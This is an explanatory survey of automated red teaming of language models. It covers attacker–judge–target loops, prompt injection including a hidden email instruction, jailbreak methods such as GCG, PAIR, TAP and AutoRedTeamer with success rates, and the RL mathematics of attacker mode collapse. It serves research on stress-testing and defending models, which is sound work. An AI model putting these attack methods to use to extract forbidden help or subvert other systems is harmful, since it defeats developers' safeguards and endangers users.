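# Generative models as automated adversaries against other models

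## The attacker, the target and the judge

Automated red teaming is the use of one AI model to find inputs that make another model fail, preferably before the second model is released. The term "red teaming" comes from the military. In the 1960s, US planners ran Cold War simulations to anticipate Soviet threats, and the practice later spread to computer security, airport security and machine learning (*Operationalizing a Threat Model for Red-Teaming Large Language Models (LLMs)*, 2024). In 2016, Microsoft put a chatbot called Tay on Twitter and withdrew it within 16 hours, after hostile users provoked it into sending racist and sexual messages to more than 50,000 followers. *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (Perez, Huang and colleagues, 2022) cites Tay as a warning and proposes using a language model to search for such failures.

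Their design has three parts. An attacker produces an input, x. The model under attack, the target, returns an output, y. A judge takes the pair and gives it a score, r(x, y), which records whether the target failed. Perez and colleagues write the attacker as a probability distribution over inputs, pᵣ(x), and the target as a distribution over outputs given an input, pₜ(y | x). In the plainest version nothing travels backwards: the attacker writes a large batch of inputs, the target answers them all, and the researchers keep the ones that the judge flags. Other versions pass the score back to the attacker, which uses it in choosing the next x. The quantity to maximise is then the expected score:

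E[r(x, y)], with x drawn from pᵣ(x) and y drawn from pₜ(y | x)

If r is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise, this expectation is the share of attacks that succeed, or the attack success rate counted per attack. It depends on both distributions, so the same target can have a rate near zero against a weak attacker and a high rate against a strong one. The rate therefore means little unless the reader knows which attacker was used.

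The design has lasted. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy of attacks published by the US standards institute NIST, names the same three parts. *Against the Achilles' Heel* (Lin, Mu and colleagues, 2025) surveys more than 120 papers and fits the automatic methods into a single search framework. *Reward Integrity in Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for LLM Guardrail Red-Teaming* (2026) adds one role, a generator that gives the attacker goals and success criteria.

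### One PIN, round the loop

*IH-Challenge* (Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues, 2026) gives a harmless example. A chatbot has a system message, a block of instructions that takes priority over anything the user types. The message forbids the chatbot from revealing the PIN 1234. When the user asks for the PIN, the chatbot should refuse.

A language model can take the user's place as the attacker. It receives a goal (make the target break its instruction) and a copy of the system message, so it already has the PIN, and the test is whether the target reveals it. Suppose the attacker opens with a blunt request and the target refuses. The judge is a Python program, which for a task like this need only look for the digits in the reply, and it reports no violation. The attacker receives that result with some diagnostics, and sometimes with the target's reply, then writes a second message, perhaps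 one that pretends to come from an administrator. Guo and colleagues describe this cycle as propose, evaluate, revise. It ends when the attacker stops early or uses up its attack budget, here a fixed number of calls to the testing tool.

Failure has an exact definition in this set-up. Guo and colleagues rank the sources of instructions by trust: system, then developer, then user, then the results of tools such as a web search. B₀ is the set of all possible replies, and Cᵢ is the set of replies that would satisfy the i-th source. If some replies in Bᵢ₋₁ also satisfy that source, the permitted set becomes Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ ∩ Cᵢ. If none do, the source's instruction is ignored and Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁. Here the system message forbids revealing the PIN, and the user asks for it. No reply can satisfy both, so the user's request is ignored, and any reply that reveals the PIN is a failure, however cleverly the user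 asks.

Most failures are harder to check. Guo and colleagues left jailbreaks out of their dataset because a program cannot grade them objectively. Developers grade such tasks with trained classifiers or other language models, whose mistakes an attacker can learn to exploit. Even on the PIN task, a target could score perfectly by refusing every message about PINs. The dataset therefore includes tasks in which the system message declares a password not confidential, and the judge counts refusal as the failure.

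Giving the attacker the judge's verdicts does make a difference. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) tested this on tasks from the same dataset, using a prompted but untrained attacker. In one condition the attacker made independent attempts. In the other it made them in sequence and could see the outcome of each before writing the next. For the same number of queries to the target, the sequential attacker succeeded in more scenarios, and its advantage was clearest when it could make many queries.

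### Kinds of attack and kinds of access

The request for the PIN is a prompt injection, an input that gets a model to follow instructions that conflict with those of its developer or user. It is direct because the attacker types it. In an indirect prompt injection, the attacker plants the instruction in something the target will read, such as a web page, an email, a file or the result of a tool. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) describes an assistant that summarises a user's email. A scammer sends the user a message with a hidden instruction to output a malicious link. Language models often struggle to tell instructions from data, so the link may well appear in the summary, and the user is the victim.

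A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to give help its developer has told it to refuse, such as help writing malware. Jailbreaks overlap somewhat with prompt injections, and Vassilev and colleagues note that an attacker can also plant jailbreak techniques in a document. The distinction still matters for the judge, which can check whether an assistant sent a private file to a stranger but has to estimate how much a reply would help someone write malware. Wallace and colleagues score that help with a rubric that compares the reply with a maximally harmful answer.

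Attackers also differ in what they can see. Vassilev and colleagues define white-box access as full knowledge of the system, including its architecture and training data. For a language model, this includes the weights, the numbers set during training. With black-box access, the attacker can send queries and read the answers but has little or no other knowledge. Grey-box access falls between the two. In practice, the categories are not always distinct. Wallace and colleagues describe their attacker's access as black-box, but the attacker sometimes sees a full record of what the target did, often with the probabilities the target assigned to each piece of text, which is more than most outsiders get.

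### Readable attacks and meaningless strings

White-box access allows attacks that require no command of language. The best-known method, GCG (Greedy Coordinate Gradient), appends a string of tokens, the fragments of text that a model processes, to a request the target would normally refuse. It then alters the string to raise the probability that the target's reply will open with words of agreement. GCG finds promising substitutions using the gradient, which measures how that probability responds to small changes in the input. It tries a batch of them, keeps the best and repeats. The objective doesn't reward coherent text, and *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers* (2025) describes the resulting strings as "unintelligible and opaque".

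Gibberish suffixes can still be effective. According to *Does the Unsafe Gradient Survive a Conversation?* (2026), suffixes from GCG transfer to other models, including proprietary ones. Wallace and colleagues, however, write that such methods often need white-box access and many queries, and have difficulty transferring to new models or settings. Gibberish is also easy to spot. In *Building Safe GenAI Applications*, Purpura, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025) report that defenders commonly block it with filters based on perplexity, a measure of how improbable a text is under a language model.

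An attacker that is itself a language model has learned from human writing, so its attacks come out as ordinary sentences. Perez and colleagues wanted well-formed language because it better represents the failures that users may run into. Users may well ask a chatbot an awkward question, but they will hardly ever type a long run of unrelated tokens by accident. Readable attacks are also easier to learn from. If a target complies whenever a message claims to come from an administrator, its developer has a specific weakness to fix, while a failure on gibberish is harder to interpret. Malicious users also seem to favour plain language. Bullwinkel and colleagues, who tested more than 100 products at Microsoft, found that basic techniques often worked as well as gradient methods and sometimes better, and that hand-made jailbreaks circulate much more widely on online forums than optimised suffixes.

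The argument has limits, because a readable attack may still be one that no ordinary user would write. One of the stronger attacks that Wallace and colleagues report is a passage formatted to resemble the target's own private reasoning, so that the target treats the attacker's instruction as a conclusion it had already reached. This shows what a skilled adversary could do, but very little about everyday use. Gradient search also still has a purpose. Vassilev and colleagues justify white-box attacks as a test against the worst-case adversary.

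### Why hand the work to a model

People can write readable attacks without any help. For *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022), Anthropic had 324 US crowdworkers talk to chatbots of several sizes and try to make them behave badly, which produced 38,961 attacks. Most of the workers came through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, where Anthropic paid between $7.50 and $9.50 for a set of five conversations. At those rates, wages for the whole collection come to very roughly $60,000 to $75,000, which a large company could easily afford, though this excludes the researchers' time.

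Varied attacks were harder to get. About 50 of the workers wrote about 80% of the attacks. Payment by the task rewarded speed, so some workers reused a template, asking for an insulting term for one group after another. Ganguli and colleagues found no attacks on the models' ability to write code, although the models had been trained partly on Python. In informal testing, Anthropic staff found a class of role-play attacks that was missing from the dataset. A language model can at least produce test cases in large numbers. Perez and colleagues used one to write half a million test questions with just one of their methods.

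Demand for testing has since outgrown the supply of testers. By October 2024 Microsoft's red team had carried out more than 80 operations, and Bullwinkel and colleagues write that the growing number and scope of products had made fully manual testing impractical. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026), the public announcement of the attacker that Wallace and colleagues built, adds that exercises with human testers take a long time to design and run, and cannot supply attacks in the volume and variety needed to train a model to resist them.

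### Finding, measuring and training

Ganguli and colleagues set out to discover, measure and reduce harmful outputs with one collection of attacks, but these aims call for different attackers.

An attacker meant to find failures should be inventive, and its success rate hardly matters. One good example of a new weakness is more useful than many repeats of a known one. Bullwinkel and colleagues therefore distinguish benchmarking, which measures harms already defined, from red teaming, which may uncover new ones. In one of their cases, they connected a jailbroken language model to speech software to test whether the combination could run a voice scam from start to finish.

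To measure how often a target fails, an evaluator must specify the population of inputs. Perez and colleagues argue that a run with no failures is evidence of low risk only on the distribution of cases tested. An attacker that searches for weaknesses samples from a distribution quite unlike ordinary use, so its success rate does not directly measure the share of ordinary conversations that go wrong. The rate can help compare targets if the attacks stay the same, and Guo and colleagues fixed a set of attacks for that purpose. But a fixed set may make a newer target look safer than it is, because attacks tailored to one model do not always work on the next.

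The unit of counting matters as much. When Wallace and colleagues compared independent and sequential attempts, they counted a scenario as a success for the attacker if at least one attempt in it worked. If a scenario contains 100 independent attempts, each with a 1% chance of working, the attack success rate against the same target is 1% per attempt and about 63% (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰) per scenario.

Training a model against attacks requires many of them, and they must be hard enough that the target sometimes fails. They must also vary, because, as Wallace and colleagues point out, models quickly overfit to the patterns in a limited set and stay vulnerable to other attacks. Attacks also become less effective as the target improves, so Guo and colleagues generated new ones against the current version of the target throughout training. Human testers then adapted their attacks to the trained model,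 a version of OpenAI's GPT-5-Mini. It kept to its higher-ranking instructions on 88.2% of prompts, compared with 63.8% for the original.

Whatever the attacker's aim, the number of successful attacks doesn't show whether they are new or ones a person could have found in an afternoon. It also doesn't show whether they are varied or one trick in thousands of wordings, or how well the target would resist other attackers with different methods and larger budgets.

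## Attackers that are prompted but not trained

The simplest attacker is an ordinary language model with a written instruction. Its weights stay fixed, so it can only learn about the target through its prompt or the software around it. According to *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (2026), such instructions usually contain a role, a goal and a fixed output format, and often some worked examples. Many also state that no ethical rules apply to the model. The methods differ mainly in how much of the target's behaviour is reported to the attacker.

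### Repeated sampling and borrowed examples

The simplest method is best-of-N sampling, in which the attacker generates N independent attacks with no feedback. As N grows, the share of scenarios in which at least one attack succeeds rises quickly at first, because the easy scenarios take only a few attempts. The remaining scenarios mostly have a tiny chance of success per attempt, so further attempts raise the share only slightly.

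*FLIRT* (Feedback Loop In-context Red Teaming; Mehrabi, Goyal and colleagues, 2023) adds a small amount of feedback. It uses a small language model as the attacker and the image generator Stable Diffusion as the main target. The attacker is given an instruction and four example prompts, and writes a similar one. The target generates an image from the new prompt, and two classifiers check whether the image is unsafe. If it is, the new prompt can replace one of the examples, so that later attacks imitate a successful one.

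The replacement rule matters a good deal. Under the "scoring" rule, the new prompt goes in only if it raises the total score of the example list X:

Score(X) = Σ λᵢOᵢ(X)

Each Oᵢ measures one aim, such as effectiveness or variety, and λᵢ is the weight on that aim. With effectiveness as the only aim, 85.2% of the scoring attacker's prompts produced an unsafe image from standard Stable Diffusion, compared with 33.6% for a few-shot method from Perez and colleagues. But only 57.1% of the scoring attacker's prompts were distinct, compared with 97.8% for the few-shot method. On a version of the target with medium safety settings, success reached 90.8% and the distinct share fell to 30.8%, because the attacker kept repeating prompts that worked. A more conservative rule, which normally changes only the most recent example, gave 69.7% success on the standard target with 97.3% distinct prompts. Even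 that distinct share overstates variety, since a thousand rewordings of one idea would all count as distinct.

Amazon developed FLIRT and has since adapted it to test its own models. *The Amazon Nova Family of Models* (2025) describes using it across several turns, languages and media to look for needless refusals as well as harmful replies.

### PAIR: revising one attack

FLIRT's attacker never reads the target's output. It only inherits a changed list of examples. PAIR (Prompt Automatic Iterative Refinement), which Chao, Robey and colleagues (2023), in *Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries*, introduced, gives the attacker the whole reply. Each run starts with an objective, such as getting the target to write a phishing email, and then goes as follows:

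1. The attacker writes a prompt, along with a short assessment of how it improves on the previous one.
2. The target answers that prompt, with no memory of earlier attempts.
3. The judge decides whether the reply is a jailbreak.
4. If it isn't, the prompt, reply and score join the attacker's conversation history, and the attacker tries again.

Chao and colleagues ran 30 of these conversations in parallel and stopped each after three rounds, so each objective took at most 90 queries. Their scores come from a July 2024 revision and are now dated. With the open model Mixtral as attacker, PAIR found a jailbreak for 88% of 100 objectives on Vicuna-13B, 73% on Gemini Pro and 48% on GPT-4, using between 10 and 24 queries per success on average. It succeeded on 4% of objectives on Llama-2 and none on Claude 2. The gradient method GCG used about 256,000 queries per objective and reached 56% on Vicuna.

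Chao and colleagues ran PAIR as a wide, shallow search of thirty conversations with three rounds each, because most successes came on the first or second query. Runs of more than 50 rounds did worse because the attacker got stuck in a loop. PAIR as they ran it is therefore fairly close to best-of-N with a little revision.

### TAP: a tree of attacks

Mehrotra, Zampetakis and colleagues (2023), in *Tree of Attacks*, turned PAIR's single line of revision into a tree. Their method, TAP (Tree of Attacks with Pruning), repeats four steps for up to ten rounds:

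1. **Branch.** The attacker reads the history of each surviving prompt and writes four variations on it.
2. **Prune.** An evaluator model deletes variations that no longer ask for the original information, before they cost a query.
3. **Query and score.** The target answers the rest, and the evaluator scores each reply from 1 to 10. A 10 counts as a jailbreak and ends the search.
4. **Prune again.** The ten highest-scoring prompts go through to the next round.

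Mehrotra and colleagues ran both methods on 50 harmful requests, with Vicuna-13B as the attacker and GPT-4 as the judge. The targets are models from 2023 and 2024, and each rate is the share of requests for which the search found a jailbreak.

| Target | PAIR: success | PAIR: mean queries | TAP: success | TAP: mean queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 60% | 39.6 | 90% | 28.8 |
| GPT-4-Turbo | 44% | 47.1 | 84% | 22.5 |
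| GPT-4o | 78% | 40.3 | 94% | 16.2 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 24% | 55.0 | 60% | 116.2 |
| Llama-2-7B | 0% | 60.0 | 4% | 66.4 |

Branching contributed most to the success rate. Without it, success on GPT-4-Turbo fell from 84% to 48%, even though Mehrotra and colleagues let the weakened version restart 40 times. Without the first pruning step, success fell to 72% and the mean number of queries rose from 22.5 to 55.4. Off-topic prompts could then displace on-topic ones among the ten that were kept.

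The low query counts cover only calls to the target. Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *AutoRedTeamer*, counted every model call made in writing and refining an attack, and on GPT-4o they reported 683 calls for TAP and 27 for PAIR. Their success rates, 66% for TAP and 53% for PAIR, were well below the table's figures, but they were measured on a different set of requests. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, argue that many conclusions about attack methods rest on invalid comparisons of this kind. The difference between two methods within one experiment is more informative than either method's score.

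### Separate attempts or one long sequence

PAIR's emphasis on short conversations is in tension with the 2026 comparison by Wallace and colleagues, in which sequential queries beat independent ones by a margin that grew with the budget. The attacker was an internal "helpful-only" model, which OpenAI had not trained to refuse, and the target was a GPT-5 series model. In the sequential set-up, the attacker could keep its attack in a file and edit it after submitting it and reading the result, or it could write code to assemble variants.

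Wallace and colleagues attribute the gain to refinement, and a simple example shows why the lead would grow with more attempts. Independent attempts all come from the same distribution, pᵣ(x), so each has the same chance of success. A sequential attacker draws from pᵣ(x | history), so its chance can rise as the history grows. Suppose both attackers start with a 1% chance, and the sequential attacker's chance rises by one percentage point with each attempt. The probability that the sequential attacker has succeeded is then 3.0% after two attempts and 43% after ten, compared with 2.0% and 10% for the independent attacker.

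No real attacker improves that steadily, and one stuck in a loop doesn't improve at all. Most evidence from outside red teaming suggests that repeated revision doesn't bring such gains. *Towards Better Exploration in Sequential Test-Time Scaling* (2026) collects studies in which ordinary models revising their own answers often gained nothing over parallel sampling, and attributes this to a tendency to return to the same answers. One plausible explanation for the difference is that a model criticising its own work gets no new information, while an attacker gets a reply from another system and a verdict on it. The 2026 attacker is probably also much better than Mixtral at using a long record. OpenAI's comparison doesn't separate these explanations, or show how much the file and coding tools contributed.

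A mixture may do better than either extreme. *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gave a model a budget of 100 agents on long tasks, including developing software exploits. Parallel teams of ten beat independent agents on 10 of 12 tasks, and a single team of 100 on all four tasks where one was tried. TAP already has roughly this structure, as does *AutoDAN-Reasoning* (2025), in which the attacker writes N candidates per round from a library of stored strategies, tries them all and carries the best one forward.

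### Systems that remember what worked

PAIR and TAP start from scratch with every objective, while AutoRedTeamer keeps a memory of earlier attacks. This memory contains past test cases with the attacks used on them, running statistics for each attack and combination of attacks, and a log of the current case. When a new case comes in, the system retrieves similar past cases, and a language model uses these records to choose the next attack.

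A second agent adds to the list of attacks. It searches an academic database for recent papers on jailbreaks, scores them for novelty and reported success, and implements the promising methods in Python. If a new attack succeeds on less than 30% of a small validation set, the agent reworks it. Zhou and colleagues started the system with four existing attacks, and it added eight more. It took some from papers and devised others itself, such as attacks based on logic puzzles.

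AutoRedTeamer was tested on 240 requests from HarmBench, a public benchmark of harmful behaviours. Against Llama-3.1-70B, the full system succeeded on 82% of requests, compared with 75% using only the four original attacks and 78% using only the attacks it had added from the literature. Adding those attacks therefore raised the success rate by about seven points, a useful but not dramatic gain. Against Claude 3.5 Sonnet, it succeeded on 28% of requests, compared with 4% for PAIR, 5% for TAP and 14% for a fixed template written by a human expert. On GPT-4o, an older system called AutoDAN-Turbo, which builds its strategy library by trial and error, did better (76% against 69%), but it needed about 60,000 model calls to prepare, compared with 82 calls for AutoRedTeamer.

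Capital One's system, described in *Adaptive Instruction Composition for Automated LLM Red-Teaming* (Zymet, Luo and colleagues, 2026), learns only which combinations of harmful requests and jailbreak tactics are promising. It starts with 50,500 requests and 13,311 tactics from WildTeaming, an earlier project that mined them from the internet and combined them at random. Combining one request with just two tactics gives more than 8 trillion possible instructions, far too many to try. In each trial, a small neural network (2,201 weights in the version that pairs one request with one tactic) rates 500 random combinations and passes the best to the attacker, Mixtral, which writes the attack. The judge's verdict on the target's reply then updates the network, while Mixtral stays unchanged.

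The network doesn't simply pick the combination with the highest expected success. It draws a score for each from a normal distribution:

r̂ ~ N(μ, σ²), with σ² = λ gᵀU⁻¹g

Here μ is the network's prediction, g is the gradient of that prediction with respect to the network's weights, and U accumulates the gradients of combinations already tried. Unfamiliar combinations get a large variance, so they have a chance of a high draw. λ controls how much unfamiliarity counts.

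Over 10,000 trials against Llama-3-70B, random combination succeeded in 8.8% of attacks, while the network succeeded in 15.5% with λ = 1 and 45.0% with λ = 0.01. Much as with FLIRT, variety fell as success rose. The lower λ produced nearly three times as many successes but fewer distinct requests among them (1,052 against 1,321), and the successful requests were more similar to each other. Some of the learning transferred between targets. A network trained with a low λ against the much weaker Mistral-7B succeeded in 25.4% of attacks on Llama-3-70B without further training.

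Zymet and colleagues also report a success rate of 93.4% against Llama-3-70B on HarmBench, but that is the share of requests on which at least one of up to 150 attempts worked. An attacker with a 2% chance of success on each independent attempt would reach 95%. AutoDAN-Turbo's 67.2% under the same limit is a fairer comparison, though Zymet and colleagues took that figure from an earlier paper rather than rerunning the system. They acknowledge that AutoDAN-Turbo can learn tactics from scratch, whereas their system searches among tactics people have already documented.

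### Refusals and a familiar repertoire

A model that its developer has trained to refuse harmful requests may well refuse to attack another model. When Chao and colleagues compared attackers against Vicuna, GPT-3.5 had the lowest success rate (69%), behind Mixtral (88%) and the much smaller Vicuna itself (78%). They suspect that GPT-3.5 was held back by its safety training and by trouble keeping to the required format. OpenAI can avoid the refusals by using a helpful-only model, which outsiders don't have. Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025), in *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, "unlocked" 22 models by fine-tuning them on close to 1,500 harmful examples. This is a form of training, but it removes refusals and doesn't reward successful attacks. Safety training doesn't reliably stop a model from attacking others, though. *Large Reasoning Models Are Autonomous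 Jailbreak Agents* (2025) found that reasoning models with a very simple set-up could jailbreak leading models by persuasion over several turns.

The other limit, which is harder to get round, is that a frozen attacker works from the strategies in its training data and prompt, and tends to rely on a few of them. Chao and colleagues gave PAIR three sets of instructions, based on role-play, logical argument and appeals to authority. The role-play instructions alone produced 82 of the 88 jailbreaks on Vicuna. In a test where they removed the worked examples from the instructions, success dropped from 93% to 76%, and the attacks became blunter and less inventive. Lin and colleagues likewise complain that automated search in general scales well but often lacks diversity.

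Stronger models get further but still reach this limit. Wallace and colleagues gave GPT-5.5 scenarios from a 2025 prompt injection competition. It roughly matched the human competitors when it wrote a single attack without access to the target, and it did better once it could query the target. On ten data-theft tasks, it did about as well as OpenAI's trained attacker on the easy ones but stalled on the harder ones.

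*Red-TTT* (2026) tests more directly how much frozen weights limit an attacker. Its attacker adjusts a small set of added weights during the attack, based on the target's replies. For the same number of generated attacks, it beat a frozen best-of-N attacker in every configuration tested and solved some hard cases that the frozen one never solved. However, the frozen attacker sampled its attempts independently, so the result doesn't show how a frozen attacker with a long history would compare with one that updates its weights.

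### The capability gap

Panfilov and colleagues asked how far success depends on the relative ability of the two models. They tested more than 600 attacker-target pairs on 50 HarmBench requests, using PAIR, TAP and two other prompted methods, with up to 25 attempts per request. For each pair they kept the best method's success rate. They measured ability with MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam across academic subjects, and defined the gap δ between an attacker scoring a and a target scoring t as

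δ = logit(a) − logit(t), where logit(p) = log(p / (1 − p))

For a given target, the logit of the attack success rate (ASR) rises roughly in a straight line with the gap:

logit(ASR) = kδ + b

The median values across targets were k = 1.73 and b = −0.79. With these values, the formula predicts that an attacker as able as its target would succeed on about 31% of requests. An attacker scoring 62% on the exam, about the level of the best one in the study, would succeed on about 9% of requests against a target scoring 80%.

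The median line leaves out four early Llama models, which resisted attacks far better than their exam scores would predict. Panfilov and colleagues attribute this to unusually heavy safety training, so a developer can evidently make a model more resistant than the formula predicts. The formula is also a poor guide to rare failures. At δ = −3.5 it predicts a rate near 0.1%, but the study reports only that measured rates beyond that point did not exceed 20%. Panfilov and colleagues also use the formula to forecast that human testers will become less effective as models improve, but they represent a person by an exam score of 89.8%. Unlike these four methods, people also carry a trick from one problem to the next.

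Which kind of ability matters is less settled. In the same study, attackers' success correlated most strongly with their scores on the social-science parts of the exam, which would fit attacks that work by persuasion. For prompt injection against agents, *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026) suggests a link with skill in other areas of cybersecurity. In its experiments, several attackers used the same frozen library of strategies against the same target, Gemini 4 Argon. They still differed in strength, and the strongest was Gemini 4 Argon itself, which was better at making a malicious tool call look like a step the legitimate task required.

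All of this uses general ability as a proxy for skill at attacking. Panfilov and colleagues acknowledge that training a weaker model specifically to attack could break the relation, but add that attackers trained against one target have often transferred poorly to newer ones.

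## Training an attacker by reinforcement learning, and why it repeats itself

Reinforcement learning changes an attacker's weights in response to what works, while a prompted attacker's weights stay fixed. In *Active Attacks* (Yun, St-Charles and colleagues, 2025), the judge's score is the probability that a classifier assigns to the reply being harmful. Training then makes attacks with above-average scores more likely and the others less likely. After enough rounds, the attacker can often write a working attack straight away, where PAIR or TAP would start a new search.

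An attacker trained by reinforcement learning tends to write much the same attack every time, a problem called mode collapse. This happens because the objective often favours a narrow range of attacks, and because training usually narrows that range further than the objective requires.

### The objective and its optimum

Let p(x) be the probability that the attacker writes attack x, and let r(x) be the average score of that attack over the target's possible replies. The simplest objective is to maximise the expected score, E[r(x)]. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) points out that the best solution puts all the probability on the single highest-scoring text, or on several texts if they tie. Better exploration or a better judge would not prevent this repetition, because it is optimal under the objective.

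Developers therefore usually add a KL penalty, which charges the attacker for drifting from the language model it started as, p_ref:

J(p) = E[r(x)] − β · KL(p ‖ p_ref)

KL(p ‖ p_ref) = E[log(p(x) / p_ref(x))], with x drawn from p in both lines

The KL divergence is zero when the two models give every text the same probability, and it grows as the attacker favours texts that the starting model would rarely write. Suppose the attacker writes only texts that together make up a tenth of the starting model's probability, in their original proportions. The divergence is then log 10, or about 2.3. The penalty is β times the divergence, so at β = 0.1 this narrowing increases the total reward only if it raises the average score by more than 0.23. The penalty also keeps the attacks readable, since the starting model gives gibberish a very low probability.

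This objective has an exact optimum:

p*(x) = p_ref(x) · exp(r(x)/β) / Z

Z is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. The proof is short. Rearranging the objective in terms of p* gives

J(p) = β log Z − β · KL(p ‖ p*)

The first term doesn't depend on the attacker, and a KL divergence is never negative, so J is highest when p = p*. Korbak and Buckley's paper treats the formula as Bayesian updating, with p_ref as the prior and exp(r(x)/β) as the evidence. The update multiplies each attack's starting probability by a factor that grows exponentially with its score. If β is very large, that factor is close to 1 for every attack and the attacker hardly changes, while a small β turns modest differences in score into enormous differences in probability.

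### A worked example

Suppose an attacker starts with three kinds of attack. Elaborate role-play makes up 1% of what it writes and succeeds 90% of the time. False claims of authority make up 9% and succeed 60% of the time. Blunt requests make up the remaining 90% and succeed 5% of the time. If all attacks of one kind have the same success rate, the formula applies to kinds as well as to single texts.

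At β = 0.1, role-play has a weight of 0.01 · e⁹ ≈ 81.0, false authority 0.09 · e⁶ ≈ 36.3, and blunt requests 0.90 · e^0.5 ≈ 1.5. Dividing each by the total, 118.8, gives the shares in the table. The last column is the success rate per attack.

| | Role-play | False authority | Blunt requests | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 1% | 9% | 90% | 11% |
| β = 0.5 | 4% | 22% | 73% | 21% |
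| β = 0.1 | 68% | 31% | 1% | 80% |
| β = 0.05 | 98% | 2% | under 0.001% | 89% |

Lowering β from 0.1 to 0.05 raises the success rate by about ten points, but the attacker almost stops making false claims of authority, even though they would still work 60% of the time. This result is worse for a developer who wants a list of the target's weaknesses, but it is the optimum at β = 0.05.

GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, make this argument in general. Z cancels when one compares two outputs, which leaves

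log [p*(x₁) / p*(x₂)] = log [p_ref(x₁) / p_ref(x₂)] + (r(x₁) − r(x₂)) / β

Setting the left side to zero gives the β at which the two are equally common. For role-play and false authority, it is (0.9 − 0.6) / log 9, or about 0.137. Role-play is more common below that value and false authority above it. GX-Chen and colleagues describe β = 0.001 as a common setting. At that setting, if the starting model is equally likely to write two outputs, a difference of 0.1 in score makes the higher-scoring one more than 10⁴³ times as likely as the other.

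Equal scores are also a problem, because the last term vanishes and β has no effect on the ratio. Suppose two attacks always succeed, and the starting model writes one fifty times as often as the other. At the optimum the ratio is still fifty to one, however weak the penalty. A rare attack becomes more likely relative to a common one only if it scores higher, so training with a pass-or-fail judge does little to bring out unusual attacks that work just as well as familiar ones.

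The formula shows that a KL penalty leaves some probability on every output that the starting model could produce. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) concludes from this that the penalty prevents mode collapse, but the remaining probability can be very small. At β = 0.05 in the example, a blunt request would turn up about once in 270,000 attacks.

### Why training narrows the attacker further

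The formula gives the end result of perfect training. In practice, the attacker learns only from the attacks it happens to write, so the kinds of attacks it already tends to write determine what it can learn next.

Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, analyse this feedback in a simplified setting without a KL penalty. Let aᵢ be the score of attack i minus the attacker's current average score. The relative share of two attacks then changes at the rate

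d/dt log(pᵢ / pⱼ) = pᵢaᵢ − pⱼaⱼ

The push on each attack is its probability times its score minus the average score, so a common attack can grow faster than a rarer one that works better. In the example, the average starts at 0.108. Role-play gets a push of 0.01 × 0.792, or about 0.008, while false authority gets 0.09 × 0.492, or about 0.044. Under this equation, false authority grows to more than 90% of the attacks while role-play is still below 2%.

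Sinha and colleagues describe the process as irreversible, which seems too strong for this case, because role-play still has the higher score and would eventually overtake with exact updates. But training uses finite samples. A batch of 16 attacks, the size Perez and colleagues used, has an 85% chance (0.99¹⁶) of missing a kind with a 1% share, and training can't reinforce an attack that isn't in the sample. Sinha and colleagues also ran a small grid game with four equally good regions, in which a standard algorithm put most of its probability on one region, even with a bonus for randomness.

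The same thing happens with attackers. *Curiosity-Driven Red-Teaming for Large Language Models* (Hong, Shenfeld and colleagues, 2024) argues that training reinforces the first few successes and that neither the score nor the KL penalty encourages the attacker to look for new ones. Yun and colleagues trained an attacker with a method designed to sample from p* itself, which should preserve some variety, but it still kept rewording a request for a private person's home address. This looks more like a failure of exploration than of the objective, since an attack may have high probability under p* and still never appear in training if the starting model almost never writes it.

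A neural network may also be unable to represent p* exactly, so training has to settle for a distribution that it can represent. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows that when β is small, even a slight advantage in success rate outweighs closeness to the starting model. At β = 0.001, a gain of two percentage points in success rate offsets a KL divergence of 20. A divergence that large allows for an attacker confined to texts that the starting model would produce only about once in 485 million attempts.

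A stronger penalty only partly solves the problem. Hong and colleagues tried several values of β with GPT-2, a small early language model, as both attacker and target. Raising β made the attacks more varied but less effective, and no value did well on both counts. A high β keeps the attacker close to its starting model, which may be bad at attacking. Changing what the attacker is rewarded for can work better than adjusting β alone.

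Research on reasoning models suggests that the problem also occurs outside red teaming. Huang, Xu and Li (2026), in *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy*, trained models on mathematics and code with five standard recipes, one of which included a KL penalty. Accuracy rose for a while and then fell abruptly, which they attribute to one reasoning strategy displacing the rest. They also prove that a fixed penalty cannot prevent this concentration when the best strategy's lead in reward is large relative to β. The loss of variety may be harder to notice in an attacker. Whereas no single method solves every mathematics problem, one trick may work on a target for a very long time, so the attacker's success rate can stay high while its variety disappears.

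### The founding experiment

The pattern was already visible in 2022, when Perez and colleagues at DeepMind compared four ways of generating attacks. They used Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters (adjustable weights), both as the attacker and as the basis for the target chatbot. The judge was a Gopher model with 1.4 billion parameters, trained on conversations between people and chatbots to estimate whether a reply was offensive.

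In the zero-shot method, Perez and colleagues gave the model only an instruction to continue a list of questions to ask someone. They sampled half a million distinct questions, and the judge flagged 3.7% of the replies, or 18,444, as failures. The instruction did not specify provocative questions, so the test was closer to a broad survey of small talk than to a determined attack.

The other methods all built on those results. The few-shot method put five of the zero-shot questions into the instruction as examples, and the attacker continued the list. Questions were selected with probability proportional to exp(r/T), where r is the judge's probability that the reply was offensive. The temperature T was 0.1, which strongly favoured questions that had already worked. For the supervised method, Perez and colleagues fine-tuned the attacker on the successful zero-shot questions, making only one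 pass through the data to preserve variety.

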